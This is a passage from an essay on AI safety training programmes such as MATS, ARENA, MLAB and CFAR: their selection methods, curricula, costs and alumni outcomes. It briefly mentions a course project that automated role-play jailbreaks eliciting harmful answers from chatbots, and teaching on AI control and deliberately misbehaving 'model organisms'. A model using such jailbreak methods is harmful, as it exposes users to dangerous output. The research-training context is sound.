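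Other organisers soon adopted MLAB's format. In early 2023 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised a two-week bootcamp based on the MLAB curriculum, and ARENA copied MLAB's emphasis on exercises.

### The first MATS cohort

MATS, by contrast, began with theory. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2021), a university group known as SERI, wanted more people to work on alignment theory. Its organisers asked the facilitators of AGI Safety Fundamentals to name promising participants, interviewed those named, and gave them a paid six-week trial of ten hours a week.

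Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. During the trial, participants worked through his reading list. Each also took a piece of existing research that Hubinger had selected, explained it more clearly and extended it. They posted the results online that December. Hubinger judged every post and decided who could go on to two months of new research on problems he had listed.

Hubinger's background shows how closely the new programmes were tied to the old ones. CHAI (2018), a notice from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, lists him among the MIRI participants at a workshop for research interns in August 2018. Linsefors, who had held the first AI Safety Camp that spring, is on the same list. Hubinger led one of the first groups on the Cambridge reading course, and he was a research fellow at MIRI when he mentored in the summer 2022 MATS round. MIRI had stopped hiring for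 its discontinued programmes, but one of its researchers was now training people other organisations might employ.

MATS explained its reasoning in more detail for that second round. The organisers believed many people had the talent for alignment research but lacked contacts, colleagues, money or a willingness to take risks. They thought working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn, and that a curriculum alone was worse for most newcomers. Mentors' time was therefore the main limit on the programme, and the organisers would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. At first they preferred fellows to work on their mentor's ideas rather than their own.

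They also wanted to support many different lines of research, so that these would not all fail for the same reason. If seven lines each have a 10% chance of success, but all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The first cohort had one mentor and one list of problems, so it gained little of this advantage. *Summer 2022*, a page on MATS's website, lists 31 fellows and seven mentors in the second cohort.

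### Testing for fit

The organisers of these programmes also argued that a few weeks of real work would show people whether they were suited to research. MATS included such a trial in its second round. Fellows prepared part-time for four weeks and then spent two weeks on a research sprint with a mentor. Only those who did well continued to the eight-week programme in Berkeley. Fellows received $6,000 for completing the first two stages and another $16,000 at the end of the Berkeley programme.

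One reader pointed out that students would have to give up other summer plans without knowing whether the main programme would accept them, which would put off the cautious people MATS hoped to help. The reader suggested two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, so that nobody's place would depend on one person's opinion.

A trial of this kind can make people more or less interested in safety research. Some people decided after AI Safety Camp that alignment research was not for them. ML Safety Scholars, an introductory programme that ran in the summer of 2022, also made some of its students less interested in safety research, and its organisers did not think this was necessarily bad. Someone unsuited to the career loses much less time by finding out in a few weeks than after several years.

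The trial still measures only what people can do in the time allowed. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* argued that a short, fixed length suits engineering-like projects and discourages conceptual work, which involves more false starts. Someone might do badly in a two-week sprint and still have a good idea after a year. MATS's first trial, in which participants explained and extended existing work, suited theorists better, but Hubinger alone decided who passed. Neither kind of trial could produce a result as clear as MLAB's working transformer.

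### Stating the aim in advance

The new programmes told applicants their purpose. AI Safety Camp said it was not trying to convince anyone, and MLAB warned people who did not plan to work in effective altruism that it would strongly favour applicants who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of the movement. This was a clear improvement on CFAR's early workshops, where AI had quietly influenced admissions.

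This was a smaller improvement on AIRCS, whose name already mentioned AI risk. Milchior knew what that workshop was for, but not how the staff would use what he said there. MATS told applicants more than most programmes did about how they would be assessed. Each mentor wrote the selection questions for their own places, and MATS published them before the deadline.

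## 2022 to 2026: how ARENA and MATS select and train people

ARENA took its format and much of its material from MLAB. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on the second ARENA course in the summer of 2023, also credited the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton's curriculum on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Universities had been slow to teach the latest deep learning, and participants said their undergraduate courses had left out transformers.

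### Getting into ARENA

Applicants to ARENA fill in a form, take a coding test and have an online interview. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Twenty-seven people, just under 5% of applicants, started the course, and 26 finished.

ARENA selects applicants mainly for technical ability, especially in Python, and for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. It needs the second criterion because its lessons are just as useful to engineers who want to make AI more capable. But applicants with that aim have an obvious reason not to mention it, and ARENA can judge them only from a form and an interview. It also advertises mostly where people already interested in AI safety will see it, such as the 80,000 Hours job board.

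ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. Of the 26 people who finished the summer 2026 course, twelve had doctorates or were working towards them, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. Earlier courses had attracted more mid-career software engineers. ARENA pays for participants' travel, housing and food but gives them no stipend. It also sends them about eight hours of preparatory exercises.

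### How the course runs

ARENA's course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety organisations and training programmes share. A typical day begins with a lecture. Participants then work in pairs through programming exercises, with some short required reading, and can call a teaching assistant through the office chat when they get stuck. At the end of the day they spend two minutes on a feedback form. ARENA feeds their answers about their partners into a program designed to pair people who work well together.

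The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The second covers transformers and interpretability, and the third covers reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In the fourth week, participants learn to write evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They spend the final week on a project.

### An exercise in interpretability

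One of ARENA's sample exercises follows a well-known interpretability paper on how GPT-2 chooses between two names. Given the words "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Participants try to find out which of its attention heads are responsible. The usual method, activation patching, goes roughly like this:

1. Measure the behaviour. The model gives every possible next word a score, so participants subtract the score for "Tom" from the score for "Anna". Suppose the result is 3.
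2. Change the sentence as little as possible so that the answer flips. If Anna gives the drink, the model should now prefer "Tom". Suppose the result is −3.
3. Run the changed sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with the output that the same head produced for the original sentence.
4. Calculate how much of the original behaviour has come back. If the result rises from −3 to 0, the head has restored (0 − (−3))/(3 − (−3)) = 0.5, or half of it.
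5. Repeat this for each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2. Then replace only what one head passes to another, to find out how the important ones are connected.

The researchers who first did this found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer attention away from it, and heads that copy the other name into the answer.

A head's output may differ whenever the names differ, yet have no effect on the model's answer. A participant who only looked inside the model might therefore conclude wrongly that the head chooses the name. Participants instead swap in the output and check whether the answer changes, which teaches them the difference between correlation and cause through an experiment that takes seconds.

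It can also teach caution. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the main copying heads stop working, so someone who switches the heads off one at a time may conclude that an important one does nothing.

Like MLAB's transformer exercise, this one has a published answer. The evaluations week is more open-ended. Participants write their own multiple-choice test, run it on current models with software from the UK AI Security Institute, and then build agents, language models that can take actions such as running programs. Participants in 2026 often complained that this week gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some also wanted more guidance on what makes a good evaluation, including baselines and statistical significance.

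Suppose a pair writes 100 questions, each with one answer in which the AI seeks power and one in which it doesn't, and a model picks the power-seeking answer 56 times. A model that chose at random would pick it 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 56 could easily be chance. Even if the model picked it 80 times, the reason might only be that the power-seeking answers sounded more helpful. The pair can't settle that with an answer key, so the week is less satisfying as a class but more like research.

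For the closing project, participants usually choose a paper related to the course, reproduce its results and extend them if they can. For example, they might use the method above to study how a model does another task. ARENA will also support other projects if they are small enough to finish in the time available. The results in 2023 far exceeded the organisers' expectations, according to O'Rourke and McDougall. One project automated a way of getting chatbots to misbehave by having them play a character, and it drew harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2. Several participants continued their projects long after the course.

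A week is still very short for research, and in 2026 participants also spent part of it on career talks and advice. Several asked for a longer project.

### The syllabus in 2023 and 2026

| Subject | Summer 2023 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 days | 5 days, optional |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days |
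| Training at scale | 4 days | No separate chapter |
| Evaluations | No separate chapter | 5 days |
| Closing project | Rest of the six weeks | 5 days |

ARENA participants in 2023 gave the lowest rating for structure to the chapter on training at scale, which covered spreading the training of a large model over many processors. The organisers decided to move its most important parts elsewhere. They also thought interpretability took up too much of the course. They believed so many new researchers chose interpretability partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it.

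By 2026 the ARENA course gave much more time to testing and supervising AI systems. It had added a chapter on alignment science and material on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its users. ARENA's examples of alignment science include the study of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The reinforcement learning week now covered a method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a sum.

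These additions suit a field in which AI systems write more of the code and people need to check what those systems do. But ARENA gave a broader reason for revising its material, which was that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months. The way participants worked had changed less than the subjects they studied, and they still built GPT-2 from scratch. When ARENA asked what else it should teach, one of the most frequent requests was how to work with AI agents that write code.

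A good reason to keep making people write the code themselves is that someone who has never written an attention head will find it harder to notice when an AI system has written one incorrectly. However, a five-week course that teaches these skills has little time left to teach people which projects are worthwhile.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS has no fixed syllabus. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) advises people who want "a structured curriculum with clear assignments" to consider going elsewhere.

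Applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. Each track contains several streams, and each stream has its own research agenda and one or more mentors. The process for MATS's winter 2027 programme had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background, wrote short answers, named two references and took the reasoning test.
2. Those who got through applied to particular streams. Applicants to the empirical track first took one or two tests of technical skill and research taste.
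3. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interviewed people or set them a task, and ranked those they wanted. MATS combined these rankings with the applicants' own and sent each successful applicant a single offer.

In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), a mathematics and computer science graduate describes going through a similar process for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their CV. They did poorly on the coding test, which mainly involved writing good evaluations of a language model's output and came with an AI assistant they found "frustratingly stupid". In the research-taste test, they had to think of hypotheses about a fictional situation involving AI and decide what to investigate first. They then spent 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words for nine streams. Eight rejected them, but OpenAI's stream accepted them after a 25-minute interview,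 and they gave up a place on a master's course to join.

The applicant thought they got the interview mainly because of their essay. If so, the mentors cared more about whether someone could propose a sensible experiment than about a test score. This is one person's impression, but it fits what MATS found in its own records.

### Centralised review

Until recently, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The writer of *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* had invitations to interview with twelve of the 40 mentors in 2024, although that was unusual. Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the others against written criteria. The mentors' streams still made the final choice, and about 120 people received offers. (MATS doesn't allow applicants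 to use language models to write their applications unless a particular task permits it.)

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives the formula for the empirical track:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched their chosen streams.

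Suppose a physicist gets 80 for research, 60 for machine-learning engineering, 90 for software engineering, 70 for mathematics and 60 for soft skills. Technical execution comes to 71. If MATS considers the physicist's experience directly relevant, the total is 40 + 24.85 + 9, or about 74. If it considers the experience distant, the research component falls from 40 to 24 and the total to about 58. MATS says it welcomes people from other fields, but under a formula like this they need higher scores to reach the same total.

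Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first and 66 joined one of their top three.

MATS (2026) used data from five cohorts to check how well its selection worked. When one applicant whom a stream wanted was compared with one whom no stream wanted, the wanted applicant had the higher score about 82% of the time. That figure is partly circular, because applicants with low scores never reached the streams. Among applicants who did reach them, it was 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

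In three MATS cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that coding skill is unimportant. Most people with very low scores never became fellows, so MATS could not see how they would have done.

Altogether, the information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors' ratings changed little after MATS partly centralised its review in the round before. Central review probably saves mentors a lot of reading, but there is little evidence so far that it finds better researchers. Mentors' ratings for the summer 2026 fellows were not yet available.

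### Twelve weeks of research

Fellows work full-time for twelve weeks, most in Berkeley and some in London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and further contact online. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

Some streams give fellows more choice over their project than others. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try out ideas before they state their preferences, and they usually work under whoever pitched the project. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and fellows choose how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost any project in the field.

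Each fellow also has a research manager, who works for MATS rather than for the mentor. Research managers meet most fellows every week to help them plan their research, get past obstacles and turn an idea into something they can finish. They also give career advice. Some have doctorates in machine learning, and another MATS manager spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. This arrangement lets MATS use mentors who have only an hour or two a week to spare. It also gives fellows someone other than the mentor to talk to when a project is going badly.

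For its twelve-week winter 2027 programme, MATS offered a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 worth of computing time for experiments. The summer 2026 programme, also twelve weeks long, offered a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 worth of computing time. Fellows also get free housing and travel, and meals on weekdays.

About three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Because the extension is much longer than the main programme, it accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend at MATS. MATS decides who may stay based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. In recent rounds, it has accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for the extension.

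The extension used to be shorter and its funding less certain. MATS's *Program Overview* for winter 2024–25 describes an extension of about four months, open to fellows who had secured outside funding. MATS now arranges the funding itself, which gives fellows more time for research but removes one outside check on whether their work is worthwhile.

### The new name and the new tracks

MATS has had three names with the same acronym. It was first called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, had become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars by the time MATS (2025) invited applications for that summer, and is now called Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

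MATS's FAQ gives the new name but no reason for it. The change matches what fellows work on. Theory was the whole purpose of the first cohort and is now one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Transparency includes interpretability but is broader. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to reduce interpretability's large share of its research and to support mentors in AI governance.

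MATS's biosecurity track and its founding and field-building track began in autumn 2026. The second is for people who want to start safety organisations or programmes. MATS justifies it on its home page by saying that the field is increasingly short of organisations. That fits the shortage of senior supervisors that employers described to MATS. But new organisations also need experienced staff, so founders may compete for the same few people at first.

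The MATS biosecurity track covers biological catastrophes in a world with advanced AI. Fellows in one stream study protective equipment and shelters against engineered pathogens. A background in physical science or engineering is helpful but not essential, and fellows there might never train a neural network. MATS still recruits openly for a cause and teaches through real projects, but "technical training" no longer describes the whole programme.

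MATS also ran its first autumn cohort in 2026, as part of a move from two programmes a year to three (MATS, 2026). If each takes about 120 people, as the summer one did, MATS will train around 360 a year, more than half the number technical safety organisations employed in 2025. Some fellows will work in policy or biosecurity rather than technical safety, and others already have jobs in the field, but this is still a very large number for such a small field to absorb.

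### From ARENA to MATS

ARENA teaches skills that MATS tests for, and both programmes encourage people to take ARENA before MATS. ARENA lists MATS first among the programmes its alumni later joined, and MATS recommends ARENA to people who need to improve their technical skills before applying. In 2026 a MATS staff member gave one of the talks in ARENA's careers week.

ARENA and MATS have had close ties from early on. Participants in ARENA's 2023 course met researchers who worked from MATS's London office, and O'Rourke and McDougall already saw MATS as a good next step for people who wanted to do independent research. Kidd, who co-founded MATS, also co-founded LISA, where ARENA now runs.

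Someone could therefore take a reading course, then spend five weeks at ARENA, three months at MATS and up to a year in its extension. Not everyone follows that order. Some of ARENA's 2026 participants had just finished a research fellowship and came to fill gaps in their engineering skills.

### What applicants must already believe

Both programmes expect applicants to arrive convinced that AI safety matters. ARENA also wants them to understand how they might contribute. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, but it advises applicants to be familiar with models of AI risk and committed to reducing that risk before they apply. Its ideal applicant knows as much as someone who has completed one of BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety courses.

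In summer 2026 MATS also tested these views. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score were wanted by at least one stream, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The number of types of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made hardly any difference.

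The score may have partly tested knowledge, because people who have read about the field are more likely to know which risks its researchers worry about most. But someone who had read just as much and reached a different conclusion would also have scored badly. The figures can't distinguish people who had read about the field and disagreed from people who had read little, or show how much the score influenced selection. The analysis recommended keeping the question as an easy and effective way to screen people.

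Neither programme spends much time on whether the case for AI risk is right, and none of ARENA's five weeks is about it. The evaluations week includes threat modelling, working out how a particular system could cause harm, but this makes the general worry more specific and doesn't test whether it is justified. Participants can discuss that question over lunch or with the guest speakers, who number at least two a week.

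One of the 2023 course's three main goals was to help participants form their own views of the different approaches to alignment, partly through reading groups. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that the reading groups were less organised than they had hoped, and planned a set of readings to match each week's exercises. In 2026, ARENA no longer listed helping participants form their own views among its goals. Its four goals were to find good participants, teach them, introduce them to the AI safety community and speed up their careers.

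MATS has tried several times to make room for such questions. In winter 2023–24, it replaced Alignment 201, an advanced reading course, with discussions of AI strategy. It has since run other strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows have engaged with them less than with its seminars. Research plans have been a more reliable way to raise these questions. In 2024–25, fellows had to state in their plans which threat their project addressed and how their work would reduce it. This makes fellows defend their choice of project, but they can still take the wider case for granted.

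Both programmes leave most of the discussion of whether advanced AI might be dangerous to introductory courses. Participants in the 2021 reading course that supplied MATS's first fellows spent about twelve hours on the arguments that it might be. A fellow who goes on to ARENA, MATS and a year's extension may never again have as much scheduled time to question those arguments.

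## Which approach produces better researchers: the outcome records

Researchers can have very different strengths, and organisations disagree about which ones they need, so a comparison of the two approaches has to start with these differences.

### What employers want

In the winter and spring of 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and other well-placed people about the kinds of researcher they needed. It promised them anonymity and published a summary of what they broadly agreed on. The summary divides people into three types:

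| Type | Main strength | How people develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Has original ideas that link theory to experiments | Wide reading and long arguments with other researchers |
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and learns from each one | Practice on a concrete problem, with other researchers nearby |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and explains the work | Ordinary work experience, often outside AI safety |

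Most employers wanted iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies hoped to clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly existed to pursue one founder's ideas, so they had little need for another connector. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, because they needed people to manage the new staff. Funders of independent research preferred applicants who would extend existing lines of work. One interviewee complained about "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

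This demand reflects the number of job openings more than the value of each type of researcher. Suppose a connector founds an organisation and hires ten iterators. The field has had ten openings for iterators and none for connectors, but if the founder's idea is wrong, all ten iterators may spend years on experiments that help nobody.

When MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, technical organisations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems do more of the day-to-day experimental work. MATS suggested that training people to set research agendas may be more valuable than training others to carry them out. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the interviewer replied that MATS had not formally checked.

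The two approaches aimed at different types of researcher. ARENA teaches the skills of an iterator, and MATS's leaders describe the researchers it trains as mainly iterators. MIRI and CFAR were looking for people closer to connectors. Of the four researchers MATS named as examples of connectors, Hubinger and Shlegeris had both worked with MIRI. This connection does not show that workshops made them connectors, and Shlegeris was recruiting at AIRCS rather than learning there.

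The 2024 interviews give the older approach some support in principle. Interviewees thought connectors mature partly by debating their ideas regularly with other people. The most widely accepted way to recognise one was for several experts to talk to the person, usually over some weeks. Few interviewees trusted coding tests or measures of general intelligence for this. A residential workshop comes closer to those conversations than an application form does, although it lasts only a few days.

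### What ARENA's participants learned

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last. The table gives the averages for its fifth to eighth courses and some other results.

| | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
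| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field | 7.9 to 8.4 | 7.7 to 8.4 | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |
| Weeks they thought they would need to learn the material alone | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Confirmed full-time AI safety posts on the last day | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

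Skill ratings rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points every time. Ratings for particular tasks rose further. In summer 2026, for instance, participants' confidence that they could build one standard kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. The task ratings are more informative because people can more easily tell whether they have built a working agent than whether they are "six out of ten" at a whole subject.

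The starting ratings are less reliable than the final ones. Some participants in autumn 2025 told ARENA that they had not realised at the start how much they didn't know. If someone rated themselves 4 before the course and 6 after it, but now thinks the first figure should have been 2, they gained four points rather than two. In winter 2026 ARENA therefore asked participants to reassess their starting ratings. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the summer most said "about right", but a sizeable minority said "too low", which would make their measured gains too large.

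These errors seem too small and too mixed to explain gains of three points. ARENA could remove most of the doubt by giving the same practical test at the start and end of the course, since it already has exercises with known answers.

Participants would probably have learned some of this anyway. They estimated how long the material from the four taught weeks would have taken them alone, and by those estimates ARENA saved them five to seven weeks. Most of the saving came from interpretability and reinforcement learning. They thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 to 1.6 weeks, compared with one week on the course. One participant in summer 2026 told ARENA that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone.

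ARENA's survey has the same main weaknesses as CFAR's alumni survey, which are self-reported answers and the lack of a control group. CFAR surveyed its alumni a year after their workshops, while ARENA's survey follows participants only until the last day of the course. However, ARENA's survey measures the abilities the course sets out to teach, whereas CFAR's best results were for feeling and functioning better, not for reasoning.

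### How many posts ARENA accounts for

Eight of the 28 participants in spring 2025 had confirmed full-time posts in AI safety when the course ended. ARENA's effect depends on how many of the 28 would have had one without it. These two baselines are only illustrations:

- If 10% would have had a post anyway, that is about three people, and ARENA added about five.
- If 25% would have, that is seven people, and ARENA added one.

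The details suggest that 10% is too low. According to ARENA, most of the eight already had their offers when they arrived. That is at least five people, or 18% of the participants, so ARENA can have added at most three posts by the last day. In summer 2026, all six people with posts had their offers before the course began, yet ARENA described that course's career results as "an exceptional return".

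People who already had jobs lined up had good reason to prepare for them by attending ARENA. The programme may have made them better at their work, but counting the jobs participants took can't measure that.

Hiring processes that began because of the course are better evidence. ARENA reported at least two such processes and one part-time job in autumn 2025, one process in winter 2026 and two in the summer. That is about six people out of 82, and some of the processes may not have led to jobs. However, most participants were still applying or planning to apply on the last day, so these figures exclude any jobs they found later.

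Open Philanthropy granted ARENA about $1 million in 2025. If the grant paid for the three courses from spring 2025 to winter 2026, which had 84 participants in total, each place cost about $12,000. Holton and Yagudin estimated that AI Safety Camp cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. ARENA would match that only if at least about 40% of its participants would not otherwise have entered the field.

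### What MATS's alumni went on to do

MATS publishes new totals each time it invites applications:

| | For summer 2026 | For autumn 2026 | For winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni | 446 | 527 | 631 |
| Publications | Over 150 | Over 200 | Over 215 |
| Citations | Over 7,400 | Over 12,300 | Over 17,000 |
| Working in AI safety or security | About 80% of all alumni | 80% of those who finished before 2025 | 75% of those who finished before 2026 |
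| Co-founded an AI safety start-up | About 10% | 10% | 10% |

The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean that alumni are doing worse. MATS's 80% figure covered people who had finished before 2025, and its 75% figure also included everyone who finished during 2025. The newer alumni have had less time to find work. They may also have faced a harder job market, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

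Citations are the best evidence that MATS's alumni produce work other people use. MATS reports an h-index of 59 on its home page, which means at least 59 of the programme's publications have 59 or more citations each, so the citation total does not depend on one or two famous papers. However, fellows usually write with established mentors, whose papers might be widely cited whoever the co-author was.

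Mentors also rate their fellows fairly highly. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what 56 of the fellows were capable of. The mentors thought 77% could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new safety research organisation. These are predictions, and the mentors had chosen the fellows themselves.

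MATS later reported on the 36 fellows in the extension that followed the same programme. About five months after the extension, 61% were working on AI safety full-time and another 22% were doing some related work. Three-quarters had published something, counting blog posts and code, and 57% of those (about 43% of all the fellows) had work accepted at a conference. A third were doing independent research, so full-time safety work did not always mean a job with an employer.

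Averages may also miss most of a programme's impact. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that between one and five fellows would account for most of its impact. If so, a programme in which 75% of alumni stay in the field could easily do less good than one in which 50% stay and one of them starts an important line of research.

### An unsigned analysis

The most detailed evidence is a set of 31 analyses of MATS's applicants and fellows, dated May 2026. The analyses are unsigned and are not on MATS's own website. Someone working for or with MATS probably produced them, because they draw on application records and private ratings that only MATS would normally hold, and they recommend changes to its next admissions round. A note about saving one data problem to "project memory" suggests that an AI system did some of the work.

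The written conclusions sometimes contradict their own tables, so the tables deserve more trust. For example, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says in its text that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its table shows 34% for one cohort and 26% for another.

One analysis covers a survey from the third quarter of 2025, to which 123 alumni replied. MATS gives results by cohort for 106 of them. Among the 43 from cohorts up to summer 2024, 79% had published something since the fellowship and 47% had a paper at a top conference. Among the 63 from later cohorts, who had had less time to publish, the figures were 54% and 24%. The survey also recorded where people worked, but those results are hard to believe. In the newest group, all 18 respondents were recorded as working at a leading AI company, and 17 of them as also working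 at an AI safety organisation.

Alumni also told MATS how the programme had helped them. Better skills were the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skills get less emphasis in the written conclusions than these counts justify, although the CV, contacts and references together had 75 mentions.

How much the field gains depends on which of these benefits got people their jobs. It gains a researcher if a fellow's new skills let them do work that nobody else could have done, but nothing if a reference puts them ahead of an equally good applicant. References can add to the field's capacity only where employers would otherwise leave a post empty because they can't tell who is good. MATS's interviews with employers suggest that this happens, since many employers rely on a recommendation from someone they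 trust.

### How much silence can hide

Alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer a survey, so the people who don't reply matter a great deal. Suppose 46% of a programme's alumni reply and 78% of those work in the field. Then about 36% of all alumni (0.46 × 0.78) are known to work in the field. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 54% who didn't reply work in the field, to 90%, if all of them do.

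The possible range for MATS's 2025 survey is even wider. MATS counted 446 fellows a few months later, so roughly 28% of alumni replied. Even if every respondent had been working in AI safety, the true share of alumni doing so could, from the survey alone, be as low as 28%.

Neither extreme is likely. Many people who ignore surveys have good jobs, and anyone can look up where alumni work without asking them. MATS's 75% may come from such a search, but MATS does not explain in its announcements how it reached the figure.

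### Whether admission scores predicted performance

If MATS could predict from applications who would do well, selection would explain much of its results. The analyses tested whether it could by using mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme, not the fellows' later careers.

The clearest numbers are for the coding test, which predicted admission but not mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. The correlations between fellows' scores and their mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

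In all three cohorts, better coders tended to get slightly lower marks for "mission alignment", one of the four qualities mentors rated. This may be a result of how fellows were selected, rather than a sign that good programmers care less about AI safety. If applicants can get in with either excellent coding or great commitment, those who got in with weak coding will tend to be very committed, so the two qualities will look opposed among fellows even if they are unrelated among applicants.

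The other information in the applications predicted the ratings somewhat better, but less well than MATS's figures of 8%, 34% and 26% suggest. The 8% comes from 57 fellows and about five measures. In a group that small, five measures unrelated to the ratings would explain about 9% of the variation by chance. In the two later cohorts, which had about nine measures, chance alone would explain about 14% and 17%.

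MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a five-hour research-engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI designed for applicants to their joint stream. MATS's admission score was almost unrelated to the results. However, everyone who took the test had already done well on MATS's score, so there was little variation for that score to explain.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation across the four qualities, so a mentor who liked a fellow probably gave high marks for everything. Because mission alignment is one of the four, the ratings partly measure whether a fellow shares the programme's aims.

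Admission scores therefore predicted mentors' ratings only weakly, but selection may still matter. The scores may screen out people who would have struggled but do a poor job of ranking those admitted.

### A few leaders and many papers

CFAR's evidence consists mainly of thirteen case studies and an alumni survey in which it judged about 22 people to have had very high impact. The group is small, but some of its members shaped the field. Krakovna helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Garrabrant led MIRI's work on logical induction. MATS has trained hundreds of researchers, who have published much more work than CFAR's records show. Its alumni also include founders, such as Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

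MATS has the higher rate, but the two rates measure different achievements. About one in ten MATS alumni have co-founded a start-up, while the 22 people whom CFAR itself judged to have had a very high impact were at most about one in forty of its workshop alumni. Most people at CFAR's general workshops also had not come to become researchers.

The programmes also differ in cost. MATS's stipend and computing budget for winter 2027 come to $43,200 a fellow, excluding housing and staff. That is about eleven times the old price of a CFAR workshop, for a rate of notable alumni about four times as high. By this crude measure CFAR produced more notable alumni per dollar, but the comparison mainly shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

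### The era, the selection or the training

Some of the difference comes from the period. Someone who left a CFAR workshop in 2013 eager to work on alignment had few employers to choose from and no language model worth experimenting on. A MATS fellow in 2026 has more employers to choose from and useful models to experiment on, and can publish a result within months. But it was easier to become a leading figure when the field was tiny. MIRI had only six research fellows in early 2017, so one good recruit could change what the institute did.

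The fairest comparison would be between programmes that ran at the same time. AIRCS and AI Safety Camp overlapped from 2018 to 2020. Holton and Yagudin found that three of the later camps had plausibly redirected the careers of eight people out of 101. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AIRCS.

Selection probably explains more of the difference between MATS's alumni and CFAR's. In the 2024 report, MATS wrote that the necessary skills take years to develop and that its main programme, then ten weeks long, could not supply them. MATS found that choosing applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable, and said that identifying them "does a lot of the heavy lifting". This admission is more credible because MATS has an interest in taking credit for its fellows' success. ARENA's job figures also suggest that selection matters, since most of the people with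 confirmed posts had them before they arrived.

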